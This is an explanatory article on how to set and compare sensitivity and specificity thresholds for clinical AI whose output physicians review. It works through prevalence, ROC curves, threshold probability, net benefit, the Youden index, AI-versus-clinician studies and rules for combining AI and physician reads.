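# Choosing between sensitivity and specificity in clinical AI that a physician reviews

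## Sensitivity, specificity and the cost of each kind of error

Medical AI systems that look for disease compute a score for each person from data such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a hospital patient's vital signs. A higher score means that disease is more likely. The manufacturer or the hospital sets a threshold, and the AI flags any case that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who are ill but also causes more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. The scores of ill and healthy people nearly always overlap, and when they do, no threshold can eliminate both missed cases and false alarms.

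In many hospitals and screening programmes, a physician reviews the AI's output and can overrule it, so the errors that reach patients depend on both the AI and the physician. The choice of threshold is easier to understand when the AI works alone, and the theory for that case is old and fairly well settled. Studies of AI and physicians also report their results in the terms of that theory.

### Four outcomes in 10,000 people

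Suppose an AI examines 10,000 people and the prevalence of the disease, the share of people who have it, is 1%. Then 100 people are ill and 9,900 are healthy. The AI's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 90%, so it flags 90 of the ill (true positives) and misses 10 (false negatives). Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag, is also 90%, so it correctly leaves 8,910 healthy people unflagged (true negatives) and wrongly flags 990 (false positives).

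A clinic that receives the flags has 1,080 people to deal with, 90 of whom are ill. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right, is therefore 90/1,080, or about 8%. It is this low, even though the test is "90% accurate" in both directions, because a tenth of the 9,900 healthy people is far more than nine tenths of the 100 ill people. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, is 8,910/8,920, or 99.9%.

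Now take the same AI to a specialist clinic where 20% of the patients have the disease.

| Per 10,000 people | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 1,800 |
| False negatives (misses) | 10 | 200 |
| False positives | 990 | 800 |
| True negatives | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 97.3% |

A flag is now right more than two times in three, but one in 37 negative results is wrong, compared with one in 892 before. The number of missed patients has risen twentyfold, although sensitivity has not changed. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, also makes the point that, for any given sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people are treated unnecessarily. Accuracy, the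 share of all results that are right, does not show this difference because it is 90% in both columns. At 1% prevalence, a device that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

The low predictive value in the first column is close to that of ordinary screening. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Australian breast screening programme recalls about 500 of every 10,000 women it examines for more tests, and that about 60 of those 500 have cancer. That is a positive predictive value of 12%, with two human readers for every image and a third when they disagree. Of every 10,000 women whose screening finds nothing, eight or nine are diagnosed with cancer within the next two years, sometimes because the cancer is very aggressive and sometimes because the readers missed it.

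Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose true disease status is known, but a physician reading a new result does not know that status. The physician and patient want to know how likely the result is to be correct, which the predictive values measure. Predictive values change with prevalence, however, and it is common to treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test and to calculate the predictive values from them and the prevalence.

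That is only roughly right, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases come in degrees, and tests go wrong most often with people near the borderline. A population with many early or mild cases has more ill people near the borderline than a hospital ward does. A test developed where disease is common will therefore typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rare. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study that compares hospital patients with healthy controls. From those results, a family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence of infection would infer that 78% of positive results are correct. In a study of the general population, the same test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which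 lowers the share of correct positive results to 50%. The 20% column above needs the same caution, since a real AI would probably not keep its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when moved to the specialist clinic.

### Moving the threshold

The 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity apply at one threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows how much changing the threshold changes both figures for a real model, ADNEX. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant from the patient's age, a blood marker and features of the tumour such as its size and solid content. It is a regression model, much simpler than the neural networks that read images, but a threshold works the same way in both. In the paper's data, 41% of the tumours were malignant.

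| Flag if risk is at least | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 91% |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 83% | 88% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold. A sensitivity figure for ADNEX is meaningful only if the row is named.

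The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the operating points, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis. When the threshold is so high that the AI flags nobody, the operating point is in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right along the curve, until the AI flags everybody and the point reaches the top right corner. A better AI's curve bulges further towards the top left, where sensitivity is high and the false positive rate is low.

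Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring would give an area of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The area is a fair measure of how well the scores separate the two groups, but choosing a point on the curve also requires considering the consequences of each kind of error.

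### The best threshold for a test that nobody reviews

Let C_FN be the net cost of a false negative: how much worse things go for an ill person if the AI misses them than if it finds them. Let C_FP be the net cost of a false positive: how much worse it is to flag a healthy person than to leave them alone. The unit can be money, deaths or some blend of harms, provided that both costs use the same one. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, write the expected cost per person as follows, with only the names of the symbols changed here:

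expected cost = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP

In the first example, suppose a false positive does one unit of harm and a miss does nine. The 10 misses do 90 units of harm and the 990 false positives do 990, for a total of 1,080. Flagging nobody would mean 100 misses, which do 900 units of harm. With these values, using the AI at this operating point with no one checking its flags does more harm than switching it off.

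A different threshold might do better, and a short argument finds the best one. Imagine lowering the threshold by a very small step at some score s. The only people affected are those whose scores lie within the step. Write f₁(s) for the density of ill people's scores at s, which measures how common that score is among the ill, and f₀(s) for the density among the healthy. Per person examined, and per unit of the step, the change

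- saves prevalence × f₁(s) × C_FN, because the AI now finds some ill people whom it used to miss;
- adds (1 − prevalence) × f₀(s) × C_FP, because it now flags some healthy people whom it used to pass over.

Lowering the threshold pays as long as the saving is larger than the addition, and one should stop where the two are equal. Rearranging that equality gives

f₁(s)/f₀(s) = (1 − prevalence)/prevalence × C_FP/C_FN

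The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this score is among ill people than among healthy ones. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the same formula for the optimal setting in signal detection theory, a framework from the 1940s for deciding whether a noisy measurement contains a signal.

The rule can also be stated in terms of the slope of the ROC curve. The same small step raises sensitivity in proportion to f₁(s) and the false positive rate in proportion to f₀(s). The slope is the first change divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio at that threshold. The best operating point is therefore where the slope equals the right side of the formula. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) adds that there is exactly one such point if the likelihood ratio rises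 steadily with the score. Otherwise, the curve can have the required slope at several points, and one has to compare their costs directly.

If a missed case is still nine times as bad as a false positive, the required slope is 99 × 1/9 = 11 at 1% prevalence and 4 × 1/9 = 0.44 at 20%. ROC curves are typically steep near the bottom left and flatten towards the top right, so 1% prevalence calls for a strict threshold with few false positives, and 20% for a lenient one. The same AI should therefore run at different settings in a screening programme and in a specialist clinic, even if the people using it weigh the two errors the same way. Clinical researchers use this rule. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies it to measurements of liver stiffness, to choose the cut-offs above which a patient should count as having advanced scarring.

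### Threshold probability

Slopes and likelihood ratios are awkward to discuss with a surgeon. If the AI's score is a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the people to whom it gives a 10% risk about one in ten has the disease, there is an easier form. Take a person with probability p of disease. Leaving them unflagged costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging them costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The two are equal at the threshold probability

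t = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

Prevalence has dropped out, because a calibrated probability already takes it into account. It is the same rule as before, in a different currency.

A threshold probability of 10% means odds of one to nine. Whoever adopts it accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive, and so treats missing a case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio applies to patients right at the threshold. Most patients above it have risks well over 10%, so the overall ratio of false to true positives is usually much lower than nine to one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applied ADNEX at the 10% threshold to 894 women with ovarian tumours. The model flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones.

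Wynants and colleagues show one way to derive a threshold like 10%, using the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness after each outcome. They put this at 95% for a missed ovarian cancer, 15% for a cancer found, 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour and 0% for a benign tumour left alone. The net harm of a miss is then 95 − 15 = 80, that of a false positive is 5, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. These estimates are rough and count only severe illness and death. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers discussed the threshold with clinicians from different countries, the answers ranged from 5% (19 false positives per true positive) to 40% (three false positives for every two true positives).

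The threshold also depends on what a flag leads to and how well the treatment works. Wynants and colleagues note that invasive surgery would normally require a higher risk than an MRI scan. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented one in five, the minimum would be 5%.

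All this depends on calibration, which often fails when a model moves to a new hospital. ADNEX underestimated the risk in the 894 women, who had 23% more malignancies than it predicted. For a cost ratio of nine to one, the theoretical cut-off for a calibrated model is 10%, but Van Calster and colleagues found that expected cost was lowest with the cut-off at a predicted risk of 6%. If an AI outputs an arbitrary score instead of a probability, the threshold has to be chosen with the slope rule or by computing expected cost at each threshold on local data.

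### Net benefit

Once there is a threshold probability, one can put a single number on how useful a test is. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives after converting them at the exchange rate which the threshold implies. The formula from Vickers and colleagues is

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

For the 894 women and a 10% threshold, this is 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.44. The unit is true positives per person, so using the model is worth as much as finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless surgery. Because nearly half the women had cancer, that figure is hard to judge without comparing it with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one scores zero by definition, and treating everyone scores 434/894 − (460/894 × 1/9), or 0.43. Using ADNEX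 is therefore better than treating everyone by the equivalent of between one and two cancers found per 100 women, a smaller margin than its area under the curve of 0.91 might suggest. Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation across a range of thresholds and plots the results.

In the example with 1% prevalence, the net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.009 − 0.011 = −0.002, which agrees in sign with the earlier cost calculation. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick way to predict this. A test beats treating no one only if its positive predictive value is higher than the threshold probability, and here it is 8.3% against 10%. A test beats treating everyone only if the rate of disease among those with negative results is lower than the threshold. At 20% prevalence the AI passes both checks easily, with a net benefit of 0.171 against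 0.111 for treating everyone.

A negative net benefit applies only to one operating point and one use. If a flag led to something milder than surgery, such as a second look at the image, a 10% threshold probability would be far too high. At 2%, which means accepting 49 false positives per true positive, the same 90 true positives and 990 false positives give a net benefit of 0.007, equivalent to finding 70 of the 100 ill people with no false positives.

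### The Youden index

Many studies choose a threshold from the data alone, without weighing the consequences of each kind of error. They usually pick the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes this method as one of the oldest and most widely used ways to set a cut-off. It is easy to compute and seems to require no value judgement.

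The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, but the number of people each point represents depends on prevalence. Among the 10,000 people in the first example, a point of sensitivity is one ill person and a point of specificity is 99 healthy ones, so maximising the index there implies that one miss is as bad as 99 false positives. More generally, the index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, and setting the right side of the slope formula to 1 gives C_FN/C_FP = (1 − prevalence)/prevalence.

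*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the weight the index gives each miss relative to each false positive depends on prevalence. One miss counts as much as three false positives at 25% prevalence, the two errors count equally only at 50%, and one false positive counts as much as three misses at 75%. The index therefore implies that a missed lung cancer matters less in a man than in a woman merely because more men have the disease, a view Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist holding.

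Van Calster and colleagues reject the method for medicine on this ground. Sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important there, and maximising the index also amounts to assuming that the best threshold probability is the prevalence. In their view the threshold should come from medical arguments about the decision at hand. The ADNEX table shows what is at stake. The index peaks at 0.73, at the 20% and 31% thresholds alike. Apply the costs from Wynants and colleagues, and the 31% threshold leads to about 4.4 deaths or severe illnesses per 100 women more than a faultless test would. At 20% the excess is 2.9, and at 6% it is 1.8. (At 10% it is 1.9, too close to 6% to separate, given the rounding in the published figures.)

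Smits criticises the index more mildly, objecting to its use by default. In screening, where disease is rare and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor, a health system may want the index's heavy lean towards sensitivity. Where disease is common and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, the index's lean towards specificity may suit it too. But any such match is a coincidence, and one has to know the cost of each kind of error to notice it, so it seems better to start from those costs.

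The same objection applies to the common practice of requiring a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%. According to *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), the threshold that achieves this minimum may imply very different trade-offs, depending on specificity and prevalence. The paper reviews 32 performance measures and recommends that every study report the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of how predicted risks are distributed among people with and without the disease. Studies may also report sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures alongside these.

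### Who bears each cost

The formulas have one C_FN and one C_FP, as though the same person bore both. A false negative harms the missed patient, through late treatment or an early death. A false positive first harms a healthy person, who goes through anxiety and further tests, some of them invasive. Wynants and colleagues mention that where waiting lists for specialists are long, false positives also delay treatment for people who need it. Clinicians spend time on false positives, and whoever funds the care pays for the extra tests.

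Patients and health professionals give different answers when researchers ask them to weigh the two kinds of error. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients (72 of whose answers could be analysed) and 50 health professionals about CT screening for bowel cancer, where a false positive means an unnecessary colonoscopy. Participants chose between a standard scan with 85% sensitivity and an enhanced one with 95%, which would find one more cancer per 5,000 people. The researchers lowered the enhanced scan's specificity step by step until participants switched to the standard scan. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false positives to find the one extra cancer, while the median patient accepted 4,250.

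Using the second number in the formula would be a mistake. It was the highest on offer, and 27 of the 72 patients would not trade away sensitivity on any terms. The participants knew that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one case in 500, so the median patient's answer implies accepting eight or nine perforations for each additional cancer found. Taken literally, it also implies a threshold probability of about 0.02%. The chance of cancer after a negative standard scan is roughly 0.03%, which is above that threshold, so these patients ought to skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. About a third of the people who refused to trade changed their minds when the researchers reminded them again of the harms. The experiment is a weak measurement of the cost ratio, but it is good evidence that patients fear a missed cancer a great deal, and that they feared it more than the professionals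 did.

Even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Another choice experiment on bowel screening, *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, found that both groups cared most about detecting cancer. But specificity (the true-negative rate) accounted for 32.8% of the weight in ordinary people's choices and only 9.1% in physicians' choices. This may be partly because physicians put 41.3% of their weight on finding advanced precancerous polyps, which left less for everything else.

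Individuals also weigh the two kinds of error differently. In the prostate biopsy example that Vickers and colleagues use, a man with school-age children may want any lethal cancer found early, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want a biopsy only if his risk is high. Wynants and colleagues hold that when physicians and patients disagree, the patients' views ultimately matter more. An AI that shows its estimate of risk allows for these differences, but one that shows only a flag applies the same weighting of missed disease against false alarms to everybody, and its users may never learn what that weighting is.

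So far we have assumed that a flag leads directly to action, but hospitals seldom use these systems that way. In flagged-only review, the physician sees only the cases that the AI flags. In full review, the physician reads every case with the AI's output available. In both workflows, patients are affected by the combined error rate of the AI and the physician, so the best threshold for the AI is generally no longer the one the slope rule gives for the AI alone.

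## How to compare an AI's error rates with a clinician's

Researchers usually test an AI and a physician separately before testing them together, and many of these comparisons lead to headlines that the AI beats doctors. That result can depend entirely on the AI's threshold. A radiologist who recalls some women and clears the rest has one sensitivity and one specificity, which make a single point on the ROC plot. An AI has a curve, with one point for each threshold, and the researchers choose which point to compare with the radiologist's.

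### One point against a curve

Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, ran several AI models on 20,187 Swedish screening mammograms. One was Transpara Detection, a commercial product for finding suspicious areas in the image. The first two rows of the table below show its results at two thresholds. The two radiologists in the table are imaginary.

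| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI, strict threshold | 70.7% | 97.1% |
| AI, lenient threshold | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| Radiologist A | 73% | 94% |
| Radiologist B | 80% | 96% |

The AI is more specific than either radiologist at the strict threshold and more sensitive than either at the lenient one. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it finds more cancers than either radiologist, or that it raises fewer false alarms.

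Yet A is worse than the AI, and B is better. A clinic that used the lenient threshold for a random 40% of women and the strict one for the rest would get 74.9% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity, which beats A on both. To match B, the AI would need an ROC curve with a sharper corner than any ordinary one has. Its sensitivity would have to rise nine points as its false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 4%, and then only one more point as the rate rose to 10%.

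The fair comparison is therefore between the clinician's point and the AI's curve. If the point lies below the curve, some threshold makes the AI at least as good on both sensitivity and specificity. If it lies above, the clinician is better at telling ill people from healthy ones, at least at that level of caution.

Even then, the clinician may not be the better choice. If a false positive counts as one unit of harm and a miss as nine, then at 1% prevalence B causes 576 units per 10,000 women (20 misses and 396 false positives), while the AI at its strict threshold causes 551. B recalls too many healthy women under that weighting, and the simplest remedy might be to ask B to recall fewer. Radiologists can also trade sensitivity against specificity, though less predictably than software.

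### Matching the AI to the readers

Researchers reduce the comparison to one number by holding one error rate equal and comparing the other. Setting the AI to match the clinicians' sensitivity shows how many more or fewer false positives it would produce while finding the same number of cases. Setting it to match their specificity shows how many more or fewer cases it would find with the same number of false positives. A health service with no spare appointments would match on specificity, while one that will not accept any more missed cancers would match on sensitivity.

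Where two radiologists read every mammogram, an AI meant to replace both has to match the pair's sensitivity, which is a harder target than a single reader's.

Wang and colleagues matched their models to the pair, who had found 524 (70.7%) of the 741 cancers diagnosed within two years. They also compared the models at 90% specificity, which corresponds roughly to the 10% recall rate of American practice but is too low for European programmes.

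| Model | Specificity at the radiologists' sensitivity | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara Detection | 97.1% | 81.1% |
| Transpara Risk | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| RSNA Detection | 94.2% | 76.0% |
| Mirai Risk | 87.8% | 66.9% |

The two risk models estimate a woman's chance of developing cancer in the next few years, and the two detection models look for cancer that is already there. Transpara Detection and Transpara Risk have the same area under the curve (0.92), and Wang and colleagues found no clear difference between them at 90% specificity. But when both are set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, Transpara Risk produces about twice as many false alarms, in 6.0% of cancer-free examinations against 2.9% for Transpara Detection.

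Whether the AI's specificity of 97.1% is better than the radiologists' depends on how many healthy women they recall. The Australian programme recalls 500 women and finds 60 cancers for every 10,000 screened, which implies a specificity of about 95.6%, lower than the AI's. If a programme found the same number of cancers but recalled only 300 women, its specificity would be about 97.6%, higher than the AI's.

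Equal sensitivity also doesn't mean that the AI and the radiologists find the same cancers. At the matched threshold, Transpara Detection missed 54 of the 524 cancers that the radiologists had found, but flagged 54 of the 217 that they had missed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the two, because each can catch cancers that the other misses. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the same images they used for the comparison. A hospital has to fix its threshold in advance, so the AI's sensitivity and specificity may be different there.

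Comparisons are easier to interpret when the AI and the clinicians assess the same cases. Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, reviewed 14 studies of AI that examines photographs of the retina for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The AI looked for cases advanced enough to need a specialist. In studies that tested AI and human graders on the same images, the AI's sensitivity was 0.98 times that of the graders (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 0.99) and its specificity was 1.02 times theirs (1.01 to 1.02).

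Suppose the graders have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of the 10,000 people they examine have the disease. The AI would then miss 18 more people and make 162 fewer needless referrals, or nine fewer for each extra miss. It does better than the graders only if a miss is less than nine times as bad as a needless referral. At 1% prevalence, the break-even ratio would be 99. With a slightly lower threshold, the AI might have missed fewer people than the graders and made more needless referrals. Luo and Wang similarly suggest that human graders may err on the side of caution, while developers may tune their algorithms to avoid false positives.

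### Averaging readers who differ

Studies often average the readers' sensitivity and specificity before comparing them with the AI's, which understates the readers' performance whenever they differ in how cautious they are. Suppose one radiologist has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and another has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Their average is 82.5% on both measures. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, both radiologists are on the same ROC curve, which also passes through 86% sensitivity and 86% specificity. An AI with the same curve, set at that point, beats the average by 3.5 percentage points on both measures, although it is no better than either radiologist at telling ill people from healthy ones. The gap arises because this kind of ROC curve bulges outwards, so the average of two different points on it always lies below the curve.

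Patients who might get either radiologist face the average error rates, so they would be better off with an AI that applies one threshold to everybody. But the hospital could get the same improvement by having its radiologists agree on how cautious to be. Plotting every reader separately shows whether the AI's lead comes from skill or only from consistency, and whether the AI outperforms the specialists or just the trainees who pull the average down.

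### Which cases, and who counts as ill

In the 14 studies of macular degeneration, sensitivity ranged from 75% to 99% and specificity from 66% to 100%. If thresholds were the main reason for this variation, studies with higher sensitivity would tend to have lower specificity. Luo and Wang interpret a moderate positive correlation (0.38) as a sign of a threshold effect, but a positive correlation suggests that some studies had easier images or better software. Sensitivity was 94% in specialist centres and 88% in primary care, which is consistent with the spectrum effect but could be chance (p = 0.08).

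Researchers often enrich their test sets with ill people, because a random sample of a screening population contains too few. In Wang and colleagues' set, 3.7% of the examinations preceded a cancer diagnosis within two years, about five times the share in the Australian programme. At the strict threshold, 48% of Transpara Detection's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would be about 14% at the Australian prevalence. A radiologist who knows that a test set is enriched with cancers may also flag more readily than in the clinic, while the AI's threshold stays the same. The Swedish data avoid this second problem because the radiologists' decisions came from ordinary screening.

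The reference standard, the method that decides who really had the disease, can reverse the result of a comparison. Wang and colleagues counted a cancer as screen-detected if the diagnosis came within 60 days of the examination, and as an interval cancer if it came later but within two years and before another screening. If they had stopped counting at 60 days, the radiologists' sensitivity would have been 100%, because the only known cancers would have been the ones the radiologists found. Transpara Detection at its lenient threshold would have looked slightly worse, at 97.7% (512 of 524). With two years of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity at that threshold was 81.1% and the radiologists' was 70.7%.

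Longer follow-up also includes interval cancers that no reader could have found at screening, because they were too small to see or did not exist yet. The analysis treated examinations as healthy if the woman's cancer appeared only after a later screening round, so flagging one counted as a false positive. Transpara Detection tended to score these examinations higher than those of women who stayed free of cancer for at least seven years (area under the curve 0.70), so some of its false positives may have been early signs of cancer.

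In the studies of macular degeneration, human experts provided the reference standard by grading the photographs, so an AI that correctly disagrees with them is marked wrong. Most of the studies also left out photographs too poor to grade. This tends to inflate the measured accuracy, and a clinic still has to manage the patients whose photographs can't be graded.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

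The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians working through a case together. The article about it, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the test procedure on *SDBench*, the project page for the article's benchmark. The system receives a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate program answers from the full case record, making up a realistic result when the record has none. When the system commits to a diagnosis, another program grades it from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

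According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them.

The gap between those last two figures shows how much clinicians' scores depend on the resources they are allowed to use. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, reported 85.5% for the AI and 20% for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that it had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. In the 2026 results, the AI's score is nearly four times that of physicians without references and a little over twice that of physicians with them. Even the physicians with references worked alone. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI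 tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* describes them as general physicians, and a hospital would normally refer cases this unusual to specialists.

The benchmark also doesn't measure specificity, because all 304 patients had a disease to find. The 83% is therefore closer to a sensitivity, and a system that diagnosed rare disease too often would lose little accuracy on this test. If 1,000 people saw a family doctor about tiredness and five had a rare disease, MAI-DxO would identify about four of the five, assuming the 83% carried over. We can't estimate from the benchmark how many of the other 995 would get a frightening and mistaken diagnosis. It would be about 10 with a false positive rate of 1%, and about 100 with a rate of 10%.

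The benchmark tracks the cost of tests ordered, and a cheaper version of MAI-DxO still scored 81%. Tracking cost is a check on indiscriminate testing, but only in people who are ill. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These cases come from hospital records, and the score again measures agreement with a recorded diagnosis.

A study planned at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston could fill part of the gap. According to KSL, it will test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms, some of whom will presumably have nothing serious. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That design would test the AI and the physicians separately, but not together.

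### Three arms

If physicians will review an AI's output, a study needs three arms: the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician with the AI. Comparing only the first two leaves out the workflow that will be used in patient care. Comparing only clinicians with and without the AI shows whether the AI helps them, but not whether their review makes the AI's answers better or worse.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, compared unaided clinicians, the AI alone, and clinicians assisted by the AI, using data from two earlier studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma. The data cover 8,723 reads in six settings, where a read is one clinician's assessment of one case. They used the Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A stated probability of 80% earns 0.96 if the patient has the disease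 and 0.36 if not. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how far the assisted clinicians moved from the unaided clinicians' score toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two.

| Setting | Reads | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
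| X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

Clinicians assisted by the AI did better than unaided clinicians but worse than the AI alone in all six settings. The evidence is stronger for the shortfall against the AI, which is between 1.9 and 3.2 standard errors in every setting. The gain over unaided clinicians is not clearly above zero in the two X-ray settings where readers had the patient's history. The AI may help less when clinicians have that history, as they normally would, but the differences between the settings with and without it are too uncertain to establish this.

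A two-arm study of melanoma would have correctly found a large benefit from AI assistance, but it would not have revealed that the clinicians' changes to the AI's estimates made those estimates worse on average. Human involvement does not always worsen an AI's results. Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark in which the AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

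The Brier reward is a limited guide to clinical decisions. It subtracts the squared error, which equals twice the average loss over all threshold probabilities t from 0 to 100%, if a miss counts as a loss of 1 − t and a false positive as a loss of t. A threshold of 80% therefore gets as much weight as one of 10%, but when researchers asked clinicians about ovarian tumours, all of them wanted thresholds between 5% and 40%. An AI could score better than clinicians on the Brier reward and still do worse at the threshold a clinic uses. Clinicians also score worse for stating probabilities badly, which they seldom have to do at work, even when their decisions would have been the same. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, so memory may have affected their answers. Both datasets come from reader studies, not from hospitals using the AI in routine care.

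A study that reports sensitivity and specificity for all three arms would be easier to apply, but the assisted and unassisted clinicians also need to be compared at the same sensitivity or specificity. Suppose that with the AI's help radiologists go from 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 85% on both. On an ROC curve that assumes bell-shaped distributions, as above, they could have reached 86% sensitivity at 85% specificity without the AI by recalling more women. Higher specificity at the same sensitivity would be evidence of a real improvement, as would a higher net benefit at a threshold probability that the clinic chose beforehand. The result would also hold only for the AI threshold that the study used, since a different one would give the radiologists a different mix of correct flags, false alarms and misses to respond to.

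## How the order of reading changes the combined error rates

The simplest way to model an AI and a physician together is to treat them as two tests. Each assesses the patient without access to the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two answers. A physician who can see the AI's output will weigh it instead of following a rule, but the fixed rules show how well the two could perform together if neither influenced the other.

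Under the both-positive rule, a case counts as positive only if the AI and the physician both call it positive. Flagged-only review works this way, because any case the AI doesn't flag counts as negative. Under the either-positive rule, one positive call is enough. A hospital follows this rule if it acts on every AI flag and has a physician read all the remaining cases.

### Multiplying the error rates

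Suppose a physician with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity works with the AI from the first example, which has 90% for both, and that their errors are independent. The physician is then as likely to find the disease in an ill person the AI missed as in one it flagged, and as likely to raise a false alarm about a healthy person the AI cleared as about one it flagged.

The combined rates then follow from multiplying probabilities, as Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show. The both-positive rule finds an ill person only if both readers do, and it produces a false positive only if both raise a false alarm:

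- sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%
- false positive rate = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

The either-positive rule misses an ill person only if both readers do, and it clears a healthy person only if both do:

- miss rate = 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%
- specificity = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

| Per 10,000 people, 100 of them ill | Cases found | False positives | Positive predictive value | Cases the physician reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
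| AI alone | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0 |
| Physician alone | 85 | 495 | 15% | 10,000 |
| Both-positive rule, AI first | 76.5 | 50 | 61% | 1,080 |
| Either-positive rule, AI first | 98.5 | 1,436 | 6% | 8,920 |

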